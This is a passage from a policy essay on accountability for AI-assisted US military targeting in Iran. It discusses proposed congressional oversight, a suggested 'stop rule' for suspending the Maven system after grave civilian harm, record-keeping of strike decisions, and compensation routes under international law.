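The UN mission can publish findings that may become evidence in a later case, but they do not bind the United States. Neither Iran nor the United States has joined the ICC, so its prosecutor would need Iran to accept the court's jurisdiction or the Security Council to refer the case. The United States could veto a referral.

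### Proposed legislation and a stop rule

Congress has more leverage through its control of funding. In June a bipartisan group of senators moved to freeze 75 percent of Defense Secretary Hegseth's travel budget until he hands over unredacted investigations into civilian harm, Truthdig reports. The measure might force him to give Congress the reports, but it would not give victims or the public a right to see them.

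A House committee's defence bill for 2027 would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to systems that influence operational planning, target development, the choice of weapons or recommendations to attack. That would cover Maven. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, welcomes the bill but objects that it requires no pause after a disaster. He proposes that credible evidence of grave civilian harm should lead to a temporary suspension of the system in comparable missions, an independent review and a public explanation.

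Hudson borrows the idea from software engineering, where a team that exceeds an agreed level of failure stops releasing new versions until it has fixed the cause. The military would object because Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran, so suspending it could have halted much of the campaign. A pause might also leave the fault uncorrected. If planners had stopped using Maven after Minab and gone back to working from the old database by hand, they would have had the same wrong entry and less help in spotting the error. The rule would work better if it also suspended attacks that relied on the suspect data until someone had checked each target again.

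### Records and compensation

All these remedies depend on knowing what the software showed and what people did with it, and the US military has not always known whether a strike used AI at all. A useful record for the apartment block would include the software version, the man's score, the threshold, the age of the data, and the presence estimate and the area it covered. It would also show what the reviewer opened, who approved the strike and why nobody phoned the residents. A force could keep such a record secret during the war and still give it to investigators.

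Blycha and colleagues observe that existing technical protocols can establish that a system had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted the authority under which it acted. Before the strike, someone therefore has to write down who holds each duty, because nobody can recover that from a log afterwards.

International law makes a state liable to compensate for breaches by its forces. The rule is in Article 91 of Additional Protocol I and in a 1907 Hague convention to which the United States is a party. In practice, the claim usually belongs to the victims' government. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice over Flight 655, and in a 1996 settlement the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting liability. The settlement came eight years after the attack and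 four years after the relatives lost in the American courts.

Individuals can ask the US military for a payment, which it may make as condolence without admitting a breach. The military rejected Barakat's claim over the 2019 attack near Barisha. The senators' July letter on Minab asked for "remediation", but the passage Reuters quoted is about corrective action inside the Pentagon and does not mention payments to families. Human Rights Watch wants states to set up accessible redress procedures specifically for military AI. Such a procedure would help most if it required the military to produce its records once a family had shown that a strike killed a relative. The family has no other way to learn whether anyone checked the target or considered a warning.
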